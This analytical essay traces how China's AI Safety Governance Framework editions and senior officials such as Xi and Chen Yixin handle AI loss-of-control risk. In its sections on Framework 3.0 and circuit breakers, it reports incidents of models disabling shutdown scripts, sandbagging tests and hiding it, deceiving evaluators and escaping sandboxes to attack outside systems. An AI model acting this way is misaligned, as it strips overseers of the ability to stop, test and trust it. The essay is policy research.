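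The treatment of weapons in 1.0 shows how the method is supposed to work, because a regulator could assign each proposed measure to someone. TC260 warned that AI could help non-experts obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposed that developers keep sensitive data in those fields out of training and trace the end use of their systems so that nobody could use one to make such weapons unnoticed. Its governance measures also called for special requirements on particular users and settings.

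Version 1.0 gave loss of control no comparable treatment. TC260 listed it as an ethical risk and gave only two countermeasures for all ethical risks. The first was that developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and the second was that AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety or health should have efficient emergency controls. Filtering for discrimination does not address loss of control. Emergency controls might stop a misbehaving system in a power station, but they would not apply to a model copying itself in a laboratory.

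TC260 also gives safety guidelines to the people who build and use AI. In 1.0, it listed them separately for model developers, service providers, users in key fields and the general public. For 2.0, it rewrote the whole section to follow a system from development to everyday use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in 2.0, including a way for developers to return to an earlier version of a model.

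### The loss-of-control passages side by side

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | Last of the ethical risks | Derivative risks; a new principle | Preface; the same principle; risks from models; derivative risks |
| What starts the trouble | The fast development of AI | A sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence | AI that improves itself; a model pursuing its task |
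| What the AI does | Gains outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power | The same four things | Takes permissions and resources without authorisation, gets past safeguards, deceives evaluators, hides abilities, refuses instructions |
| Status of the danger | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out | Self-improvement already visible; several incidents reported |
| Feared result | AI competes with humans for control | The same | Progress exceeds human foresight and control; people can't interrupt or reliably test a system |

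In version 2.0, TC260 kept the whole scenario from the year before, including the contest for control, and added a possible cause, "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" (translated in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). If AI improves gradually, regulators can test each new model and tighten the rules as they go, but a sudden leap is harder to manage because it could happen between tests.

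In the preface to 2.0, TC260 wrote that AI breakthroughs over the previous year had been "beyond expectation", and mentioned high-performance reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These advances may have prompted the drafters to allow for a bigger, unexpected leap. They did not say what evidence they had for a leap or how anyone would recognise one.

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes a larger change. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has already begun to show (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what people can foresee and control, and says that this calls for attention and vigilance.

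So TC260 treats self-improvement as already under way, but loss of control as an open question. In the preface, it first warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated, larger and more intelligent, and that dangers in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world. It introduces self-improvement only afterwards, as a longer-term issue.

Later in 3.0, under the heading "behaviour deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期), TC260 says that an individual model may break rules to complete a task or reach a goal. It may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation and bypass safeguards. It may even actively deceive the people testing it, conceal what it can really do, or refuse a user's instructions.

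This entry is closer to the technical research than the scenario in 1.0 was, because the model misbehaves only when doing so helps it complete an assigned task. Testers can look for this behavior in current systems, but there is no agreed test for machine self-awareness.

A box beside the entry gives three kinds of incident, which TC260 attributes to industry reports:

- After users told them to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their tasks.
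- Some models noticed that they were in a test, deliberately performed worse and covered up what they had done, in order to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores used weaknesses in their environment to break out of isolation, and intruded into real systems outside.

TC260 does not name the models, the companies or the reports, so readers of the box cannot tell whether any of its examples is Chinese. The last example resembles a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) attributes that intrusion to escaped OpenAI agents. It also reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a British government testing environment in August.

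The framework concludes that such behaviour creates new problems for people's ability to control and interrupt a system, and for the validity of safety tests. "Controllable" clearly has its technical meaning here. The framework also admits that a good test result may be less reliable than it appears, which is awkward for a policy that relies heavily on testing.

Self-improvement and the deception of testers, two dangers that 1.0 left out, now appear in the text. Both were on the list of red lines that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024. But the additions seem to be a response to real incidents rather than to the scientists' list. Such incidents had been reported by 2026, and TC260 says in the box that it read about them.

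The new entry also appears earlier in the list. In 1.0, loss of control was the last of 26 risks, after a paragraph on changing views of employment, fertility and education. In 3.0, deviant behaviour is the fourth risk in the first group, after hallucination, unreliable safety mechanisms and attacks through malicious instructions. This placement presents it as a current technical problem and makes it sound more like a defect that engineers can repair than a threat to humanity. TC260's introduction to the risk chapter separately mentions the larger danger of AI escaping human control (脱离人类控制) as a possible derivative risk.

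### The principle of preventing loss of control

The first edition's four principles covered tolerance for innovation, agile governance, the combination of technology with management, and international openness. In version 2.0, TC260 added a fifth, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). This gives loss of control more prominence than an entry in a list of risks would, because the principles are supposed to guide the rest of the document.

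In 3.0 the principle singles out loss of control over the behaviour of AI agents as a prominent risk. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Its last sentence, on ensuring that AI always remains under human control, also appears in the 2021 ethical norms and the Global AI Governance Initiative, but neither of those texts names a danger alongside it.

TC260 also changed the first principle. In 1.0, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individuals' rights, and in 3.0 it added risks to human survival and development. The passage still begins by encouraging innovation, and it proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision and make mistakes without the usual consequences.

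### Weapons knowledge as a form of *shikong*

In 2.0, TC260 also warns of loss of control over the knowledge and capabilities needed for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, a use of *shikong* that the Tsinghua glossary also records. It notes that developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about these weapons. Some systems can also retrieve documents from outside their training data while they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. TC260 says extremists or terrorists could use the training knowledge and the retrieved documents to acquire know-how and even to design, make and use weapons. It fears that this would undermine existing control regimes and increase the danger to peace in every region.

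This use of the word is less strange in Chinese than in English. Tsinghua CISS defines control in general as keeping something within bounds, and that something can be knowledge as well as a machine. Chinese officials have long treated the materials and expertise for such weapons as things states must keep under control.

Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training data includes dual-use knowledge. The countermeasure has changed less than the description of the risk. They quote TC260 asking developers to exclude sensitive data in these fields from training, which it had already asked in almost the same words in 1.0. Excluding the data would not stop a system from finding a document through retrieval, which TC260 itself names as a route to the knowledge.

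TC260 also uses *shikong* ("loss of control") for other kinds of failure. In 1.0 it applied the term to AI in finance, energy or traffic that fails because of improper use or an outside attack. In 3.0 it describes a single robot going out of control in a warehouse or on a production line and setting off a chain of accidents. The number of times the word appears in each edition would therefore be a poor measure of how worried the drafters are about AI that resists human command.

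### Circuit breakers and the final human decision

Version 2.0 included countermeasures specifically for loss of control over AI systems, proposing "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker automatically interrupts a system when it passes some limit, and one-click control lets a person stop it at once. Two years earlier, Ambassador Zhang Jun had asked at the UN for a stop button.

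TC260 also added an appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, with human control at the top. Under this principle, people should set up controls at the critical stages of an AI system and keep final authority over decisions. The principle resembles the 2021 norms, which gave users the right to end an AI system's operation, but goes further by involving people in the process. TC260 kept the appendix in 3.0.

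The incidents in the 3.0 box show how such controls could fail. A stop button works only if the AI can't interfere with it, and some of the models described in the box changed the script meant to shut them down. The person making the final decision also needs accurate information about the system, and a model that hides its abilities would withhold it. An effective circuit breaker would probably have to run on equipment and software that the AI has no permission to access. Version 2.0 presented the switch as a solution, so TC260's recognition in 3.0 that interruption has become a challenge is an advance.

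### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies release many of them, and the government has generally been supportive. In 1.0, TC260 mentioned only that flaws in a foundation model could pass to products built on it. Sheehan and Singer consider 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open weights. In that edition, TC260 warned that defects could spread as users adapted a model, and that open models made it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

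The only corresponding countermeasure was to assess the spread of such flaws more thoroughly. Sheehan and Singer rightly found this unsatisfying. An assessment may detect an inherited defect, but it does not stop a criminal from deliberately removing the safeguards.

In version 3.0, TC260 describes the problem more precisely, saying that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that the developer cannot fix every copy with an update. This also limits circuit breakers, because a company cannot shut off copies on other people's computers.

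TC260 also criticizes, at greater length, closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers. It says that their developers design the safety mechanisms alone, that outsiders find these mechanisms hard to check, and that users can't adjust them. These criticisms are fair, and they also suit China's commercial position. Most of the leading closed models are American, and The Straits Times notes that Chinese developers promote open weights partly because security teams can inspect and modify them. TC260 does not ask anyone to stop releasing open models that exceed some level of danger.

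### Grading the risks

Regulators facing a list of nearly 30 risks need a way to decide where to start. In 1.0, TC260 recommended grading AI systems and registering the most capable ones, but didn't explain how to set the grades. In 2.0, it introduced three factors for grading: how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. In 3.0, it kept these factors, set out the grading principles in an appendix, and asked for countermeasures to match the grade.

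A system can score high on one factor and low on another, so the result depends on how regulators weigh them. A customer service chatbot with tens of millions of users would score high on scale and perhaps low on intelligence, while a much more capable model used only by a company's own researchers would score high on intelligence and very low on scale. The chatbot ranks higher by the number of people exposed, but the internal model may matter more for loss of control because it could misbehave before it had any customers.

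TC260 left much of that to sector regulators, which version 2.0 called on to adapt the scheme to their own fields. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as still high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". A health regulator can grade a diagnostic tool fairly easily, but it is less clear who would grade a general-purpose model that nobody has yet put to a particular use.

### Agents, robots and cyberattacks in 3.0

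AI agents are the main new subject of the third edition. According to the preface, AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The longest of the three appendices is a risk management framework for agents, which takes up nine pages in the Chinese text, compared with three for the appendix on grading and two for the one on trustworthy AI.

Agents also come first among the application risks, a place that 1.0 gave to the safety of information and content. TC260 divides their risks into four kinds:

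- **Identity and permissions:** someone steals or fakes an agent's credentials, or its owner gives it too much access, and it carries out sensitive operations without authority.
- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent misunderstands what its user wants, strays from the task, or comes to pursue an attacker's goal.
- **Use of tools:** an attacker tampers with the software that the agent calls on, or with the answers it gets back.
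- **Memory:** the agent keeps things it should not, remembers them wrongly, or lets someone steal or corrupt them.

Most of this is ordinary security work applied to a new product. Attackers and careless owners cause much of the harm, although an agent could also cause harm on its own by misreading its instructions. The next group covers embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. TC260 lists faulty perception, injuries, emotional dependence and failures that spread from one machine to others.

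The section on cyberattacks comes much nearer to loss of control. TC260 warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task could break the rules, form an intention to attack on its own and carry it out. In a serious case, this could cause a widespread incident without warning. TC260 explains in a second box that this might happen when operators give an agent access to networks, programs and files. If behavioural limits, isolation and monitoring are all too weak, faulty reasoning can turn directly into real actions. TC260 adds that, in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks and have broken out of their test environments.

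Wen Yuheng gave a similar reason for the new emphasis, saying that what agents do in virtual space now has tangible real-world effects. The focus gives the CAC something definite to supervise, because a company can limit an agent's permissions today. In 2024, the drafters gave companies no practical way to address the risk of an AI that might one day seek power.

### Shared guidelines on catastrophic risk

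In the opening statement of aims in 3.0, TC260 calls for active study of consensus guidelines (共识性准则) for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. China had already accepted the word "catastrophic" (灾难性) at Bletchley, but here a body under the CAC uses it in a domestic document for Chinese companies and officials.

The commitment is modest because TC260 only wants people to study the guidelines, and it does not say in that passage which catastrophes it means or who would have to agree. The same sentence still makes innovation the first priority. Experts at the CAC's own Wuzhen conference had asked for international consensus on keeping AI under control ten months earlier, so the idea was already familiar to people around the regulator.

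The corresponding passage in 1.0 included a promise to safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests, which is no longer in the opening statement of 3.0. National security remains in the first principle. The editors may have cut the promise to avoid repetition, so the omission is weak evidence that sovereignty has become less important to them.

The preface has a similar small change. TC260 cited the Global AI Governance Initiative in 1.0, but in 3.0 it refers to finding the right answers to the four questions about AI that Xi raised in July 2026. The principle on cooperation now names the new World AI Cooperation Organization as an authoritative and open platform. In 2.0, according to Geopolitechs, the drafters had mentioned the UN and groups such as the G20 and BRICS. A day after the release of 3.0, Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework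 Amid Rising Concerns Over Technology Risks* (2026) reported that Beijing was backing a UN-led framework.

### What surrounds these passages

Loss of control is only one of the Framework's concerns. Version 3.0 lists 17 inherent risks, one of which is deviant behaviour. Seven concern data, including poisoned or badly labelled training material, leaks of personal information, and defects in synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training other AI systems. The first risk listed is hallucination. TC260 attributes it to fitting a complex world with limited data, and says that judgments based on statistics cannot be completely reliable.

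All three editions address politically unwelcome content. In 1.0, TC260 listed threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI for "cognitive warfare", including interference in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. In 3.0, it warns that attackers or unsuitable training data could cause a model to produce illegal information. Sheehan and Singer expect such content to remain the main concern of China's binding AI rules. The Framework does not rank its risks overall, so it does not show whether the CAC is more worried about deceptive models or prohibited content.

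The framework also lists foreign supply cut-offs as a risk. In 1.0, TC260 warned that certain countries might maliciously disrupt the AI supply chain through technology barriers and export restrictions, cutting off chips, software and tools. In 3.0, it accuses individual countries of exploiting technological monopolies and export controls, in wording close to that of the 2023 Initiative, and adds services to what China could lose. The entry has the same formal status as the one on models that deceive their testers.

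The broad meaning of *anquan* makes it natural to cover unreliable models and dependence on foreign chips in the same document, though an American reader might expect to find them in separate documents on technology and trade. A Chinese company that depends on a foreign chip and a Chinese tester who can't trust a model's answers both lack control over something important.

### Official explainers

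The CAC posted expert commentaries about version 2.0 on its website. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote that the main objective had changed from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, and called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Wang described the aim as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

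Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, wrote that the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival and development. Hong considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates because it brought existential dangers into policy considerations, such as the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. Hong also praised the new edition for matching international practice on labelling AI-generated content, and presented it as a Chinese solution for global governance.

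These commentaries are useful because the CAC chose to publish them, but in places they go further than the Framework itself. Both of Hong's examples were already in 1.0, and 2.0 gave them more space, a principle and some countermeasures. Wang's claim about the main objective is hard to reconcile with a document in which innovation comes first and most entries concern other matters. Sheehan and Singer treat the commentaries as evidence of how influential scholars read the Framework, but warn that such commentaries are an imperfect guide to future regulation.

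When 3.0 came out, people from the two named drafting bodies explained it on state television in much more practical terms, as reported in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a three-layer assessment system in which companies test their own products, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Li wanted the content of the tests to change as the technology does. Changing the tests could help catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a familiar test, though Li did not mention this problem.

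Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, said regulators needed to coordinate better where AI overlaps with data security and personal information. He also saw an urgent need for regular professional testing to find polluted training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of models' safety guardrails. The gaps he wanted to close first were mostly familiar ones in cybersecurity. Neither Wang nor Li mentioned AI escaping human control in the television report, though a short item can't cover everything in a long document.

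## How the language reached Party leaders and the security agencies

TC260 can describe a danger in detail but cannot order a ministry to act on it, as the Party's leaders can. Until 2024, those leaders had said very little about AI safety. Over the next two years, their statements went from a single clause about oversight to a public speech in which Xi named loss of control.

### One clause in July 2024

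The Third Plenum of July 2024 set economic and social policy for the following years. In the official English version of its decision, the Central Committee called for China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan suggests a more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a task for a regulator.

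The Committee did not name a danger, so Sheehan looked at where it had put the clause. It is in the part on national security, in a subsection on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. Since the Committee dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere, Sheehan concludes that it had large-scale threats to public safety in mind here, not politically unwelcome output. That seems right, but the clause's position is better evidence of how officials planned to manage AI risk than of what they thought AI might do. Contaminated food, for example, can kill many people without resisting human control, so placing AI in the same subsection does not show that officials feared losing control of it.

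The official explainer issued with the decision didn't settle the matter. It mentioned AI's effects on employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", all of which the State Council had already listed in its 2017 Plan. The reference to the safety of large general-purpose models came later, in the Jiangsu official's People's Daily article, and a provincial official's article has much less authority than a plenum document.

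That December, an office head at CICIR, the security think tank, predicted in an essay that AI safety would be a "key area of work for the next five years" because the plenum had included it. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the essay rejected developing first and governing later, recommended preventing misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, and counted slower development than other countries among the risks of AI. The essay did not explicitly discuss loss of control.

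### Emergency planning in early 2025

On 25 February 2025 the government released a new National Emergency Response Plan, replacing one from 2005. The plan lists AI safety among the risks that officials need to monitor, with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, Xi led a Politburo study session on "constructing a safer China". The session placed AI under public security, along with industrial accidents and food safety, and favoured "preemptive prevention".

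Emergency planners' routine for such hazards is to watch for signs of trouble, warn people and respond. A local official knows roughly what to look for in an animal epidemic, but an AI emergency is much harder to recognise. Concordia AI noted that detailed measures for frontier AI had yet to appear.

Economic planners were slower to take up the subject. The government's work report to the legislature's annual meeting in March mentioned large models and embodied AI for the first time but did not address AI safety. The state planning commission did write of "integrating safety and ethics into AI R&D and applications", which Concordia AI identifies as the commission's first explicit mention of AI safety.

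### The Politburo sessions of April 2025 and January 2026

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi told the other leaders that AI brought "unprecedented development opportunities" and "unprecedented risks and challenges". According to Concordia AI, the Chinese government had not used the second phrase about AI before. Xi called for faster work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines, and for "systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

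Concordia AI considers this one of the most specific references to safety mechanisms in a high-level document up to that time. It was not specific about the risks, however. The published summary did not mention generative AI or AGI, and much of it concerned self-reliance in chips and software, tax incentives and government procurement. The guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is an expert in computer vision and computing architectures who had rarely discussed large models in public. Concordia AI suggests that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek may have increased the leaders' interest. Xi visited an AI start-up centre in Shanghai four days after the session.

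Xi first warned of loss of control at another study session in January 2026, six months before he used the term in Shanghai. The session was about future technologies in general, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, notes in DigiChina's collection of comments. The warning could therefore apply to any powerful new technology, so it is weak evidence that Xi was worried about AI in particular.

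The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, gave officials another reason to treat AI as a security matter. When the State Security Minister published an essay on AI in September 2026, Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) introduced it with a line about carrying out the Plan's reforms to "modernise the national security system and capacity" (推进国家安全体系和能力现代化). This phrase is broader than AI and older than the Plan, since the same words are in the title of the last chapter of the State Council Information Office's May 2025 white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025). The link to the Plan therefore shows which part of the state expected to handle AI risk, but it doesn't show that the planners had loss of control in mind.

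### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in person for the first time. The government published the whole speech in Chinese and English, whereas outsiders had known his fullest earlier remarks on AI only from summaries of Politburo sessions. Yunnan province's foreign affairs office posted the two versions paragraph by paragraph, which makes them easy to compare.

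Near the beginning, Xi posed four questions. The first, in the official English version, is "How to get along with thinking machines?" The others ask how to ensure *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit from AI when the divide keeps widening. The official translators rendered *anquan* as "security", while a translation that the Sinocism newsletter produced with the AI model Claude and then edited uses "safety" (Xi, 2026, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

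The verb in the first question, *xiangchu* (相处), is an everyday word for getting along with neighbours or colleagues. Xi was asking how to live with intelligent machines rather than how to stop them. Arcesati sees a vision in the speech, developed over a decade, of people collaborating with machine intelligence, and argues that the Party regards firm human control as a precondition for that collaboration.

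Xi then made four points, on innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. On risk, he said that AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity" and that countries should take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). The two Chinese terms match the names of the first and third classes of risk in version 2.0 of TC260's Framework. In English, the Framework's 衍生 is usually translated as "derivative" rather than "secondary". Xi covered part of the second class, risks from applications, by calling on countries to prevent abuse and malicious use, but he did not name it.

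In the same passage, Xi asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control", a demand he had already made in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Without naming the United States, he then raised a familiar complaint about countries "overstretching the national security concept" and putting their own security above that of others.

The new wording came in the last substantial paragraph, after he had promised training places and weather-warning systems to developing countries. In the official English, he said that with AI advancing so fast, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese links the two more tightly, using the structure 越是……越要 to say that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). He was calling for safeguards to keep up with the technology rather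 than for the technology to slow down.

Xi also compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", and said that China's laws and ethical rules were there to help it run well. Three years earlier, Ambassador Zhang Jun had warned the Security Council about AI becoming a runaway wild horse.

### The Foreign Ministry's shorter version

Many foreign readers will have seen only the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), which does not mention loss of control.

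| Wording in the Chinese speech | Full English text | English summary |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent and derivative risks (内生和衍生风险) | "inherent and secondary risks" | The same |
| Always under human control (始终处于人类控制之下) | Included | Included |
| Safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控) | "safe, secure and controllable" | The same |
| Trusted tool of humanity (可信工具) | Included | Missing |
| The fine steed (千里马) | Included | Missing |
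| Measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控的措施) | "measures to forestall loss of control" | Missing |

The omission looks like ordinary shortening. The ministry cut the whole paragraph that contained the phrase, along with an ancient proverb and several images from elsewhere in the speech, but kept the stronger demand for permanent human control. The Chinese text that Sinocism translated also came from the ministry. State media published the full English version, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), the same day, so it is unlikely that anyone was trying to hide the phrase from foreigners. The ministry's first summary of the Lima meeting in 2024 had also left out points about AI that appeared in its longer account.

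The English translation introduced other differences. In the Chinese, Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重). The English says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which sounds more cautious than the original. The translators also replaced "reliable" with "secure" in the set phrase, so a reader tracking the English wording might see a change of policy even though the Chinese wording had not changed.

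### What analysts made of the speech

Arcesati calls the closing line Xi's first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI. The Party publishes only summaries of what he tells the Politburo, so he may have mentioned them earlier. She thinks the phrase probably means AI systems going wrong, and that "inherent" may show that he worries about flaws in the design of models. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the international AI safety community's concern about alignment. An essay published in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech treated human control more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgment and power in an age of AI.

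Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, gives more weight to Xi's placement of the subject. In her experience, leaders used to mention safety last or briefly among other governance topics, but this time Xi gave it a prominent place and asked for early warning. He had also spent more time on AI safety at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models. When they lagged behind American ones, she argues, officials could treat foundation-model safety as a distant concern and regulate applications. Now that they are approaching the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share these concerns. The dates fit her account, since the April 2025 session also followed a Chinese success, but they would fit equally well if stronger models had simply made officials more worried. Lu leaves open whether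 the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects the speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can release, although Xi also used it to reaffirm his support for open-source AI. Her prediction is reasonable but goes beyond what Xi said. He addressed his call for laws and warning systems to all countries, said of China only that it was "continuously improving" its rules, and did not mention testing before release.

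The official Chinese explanation was less dramatic than any of these readings. Two days after the speech, Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) quoted the line on loss of control and warned that out-of-control AI could turn against human wellbeing (反噬人类福祉). Its examples of the dangers were biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of personal data. It said that "trusted" meant safe, reliable and controllable, and that this did not mean putting AI in shackles. It did not describe a model that deceives its testers or escapes from a laboratory. A Chinese official who relied on this commentary would learn that Xi cared about loss of control, but could easily take the term as a new name for familiar problems.

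### The route of one set phrase

Xi's list of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response (法律法规、技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) is long and distinctive enough to follow from text to text.

| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Monitoring and early warning for biosecurity; only "oversight systems" for AI |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Emergency response for AI |
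| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | AI among the risks to monitor |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo study session | Technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's WAIC speech | The same three, with laws and regulations in front, to keep AI always under human control |
| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | All four, under the principle of preventing loss of control |

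The terms came from bodies below the leadership or from other fields. "Monitoring" and "early warning" are standard terms in disaster and disease control, and the plenum had applied them to biosecurity before the Politburo applied them to AI. TC260 had included emergency response in the first edition of its Framework. In a commentary, a researcher at a government centre for evaluating information security highlighted that provision and those on human control and value alignment.

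The finished list came from Party leaders. The Politburo summary is the earliest text in the table to combine the three mechanisms. In July 2026, Xi added laws to the list and changed its stated purpose from keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable to keeping it under human control. Two months later, TC260 used all four items and the sentence on human control in a single principle, and cited Xi's four questions in its preface. Because the items appear in the same order and only two months apart, copying is much more likely than coincidence.

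The terms for the risks appear to have moved in the opposite direction, from experts to leaders. TC260 had listed loss-of-control risk in 2021, and in September 2025 it used the four-character phrase *fangfan shikong* (防范失控), "preventing loss of control", in the heading of a principle. Xi used the same phrase ten months later. The categories of inherent and derivative risk also appeared in the Framework before they appeared in the speech. So experts seem to have named the risks, while leaders decided which institutions should respond. Drafters of technical documents then adopted the leaders' version in their own texts.

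This conclusion depends on dates and wording, because nobody has published an account of how Xi's speechwriters worked. It may also exaggerate the distance between the two levels. The CAC guides the Framework and is also the office of a Party commission, so the same officials could have helped with the speech and then reused their own phrases in version 3.0.

Scholars and newspapers also used Xi's wording. A professor at Fudan University took the third question as the title of an article in Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *How to tackle ethical challenges by technologies through adaptive governance?* (2026), the article dealt with chatbots that flatter their users and AI agents that collude with one another, neither of which Xi had mentioned. In November, a People's Daily essay on cybersecurity opened with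 the four questions. On 1 December, another essay in the newspaper began with Xi's heading on risk, which includes the phrase "secure and controllable". Xi's questions are broad enough that authors can cite them as official backing for raising almost any concern about AI, including loss of control.

### The security minister's essays

Chen Yixin (陈一新) heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and secret police service. In April 2025, ten days before the Politburo session, he published a long essay on national security in Qiushi, the Party's theoretical journal. AI was the only technology he named in a paragraph on technological change. He called its development "explosive" and said that AI and other new technologies could reshape civilisation and the global balance of power. He also accused advanced countries of maliciously blocking others from catching up. He wanted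 better risk assessment so that technologies would be safe, reliable and controllable, but he did not describe a machine acting against its operators.

Chen's second essay, published in the CAC's own journal in September 2026, was entirely about AI. He introduced it as a study of Xi's instructions. The instruction he quoted at the start, on keeping "the initiative in the development and governance of artificial intelligence", dates from the April 2025 session, not from the Shanghai speech. The translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) links the quotation to the earlier text. Chen then called innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement.

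He listed six risks, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长:人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces in Chinese:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which threatens political, institutional and ideological security.
2. AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws and the development of malicious programs, endangering critical infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies collect data with AI, and Chinese users leak it by putting sensitive material into foreign products.
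4. Some countries use export controls, technical standards and closed systems to preserve a monopoly.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions disrupt social governance faster than the law can adapt.
6. AI changes warfare, as the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran has shown.

Chen does not list loss of control among the six. The closest is the fifth, which mentions opaque algorithms and unclear responsibility for decisions. Most of the others involve a human enemy using AI that works as intended. When he writes about agents being taken over remotely, he means an attacker seizing control of them, not agents escaping human control.

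Chen supported the first warning by citing the size of the Chinese market, with more than 500 million users by June 2026 and 140 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models process) every day. But he probably put this warning first for reasons that have little to do with AI. The 2025 white paper has a section on putting political security first (坚持把政治安全摆在首位), and it lists upholding the Party's rule first among five security tasks and safety in emerging fields last. A minister who applied that doctrine to almost any technology would begin with political security. The order of the warnings is therefore better evidence of his ministry's purpose than of which risk he thinks most likely.

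Chen's second warning names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyberattack and defence. He foresaw "AI versus AI" and wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws in bulk and link them into complete attacks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China and did not discuss China's own offensive operations. The fear of such models is well founded, and Western governments share it. They had issued similar warnings in June, and days before the essay appeared, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for unknown flaws in a security product.

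Another official had described the same advances differently less than two weeks earlier. On 1 September, Wang Lihong (王丽宏), a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, presented five AI risks to the press, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The second was that "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险) was emerging. Wang referred to recent incidents at several technology giants in which agents under safety evaluation had escaped their sandboxes and attacked real outside systems. She also accused certain countries of using false test reports to discredit other countries' models. Wang and Chen agreed about American hostility and the new power of AI in cyberattacks, but only Wang warned that the models themselves might be hard to contain.

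The difference matches their jobs, since the CAC supervises AI products and Chen's ministry counters espionage. Two months after Xi's speech, a minister could also publish a list of AI's main risks that left out the one Xi had named. The CAC's journal printed Chen's list the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0, which treats loss of control as a prominent risk.

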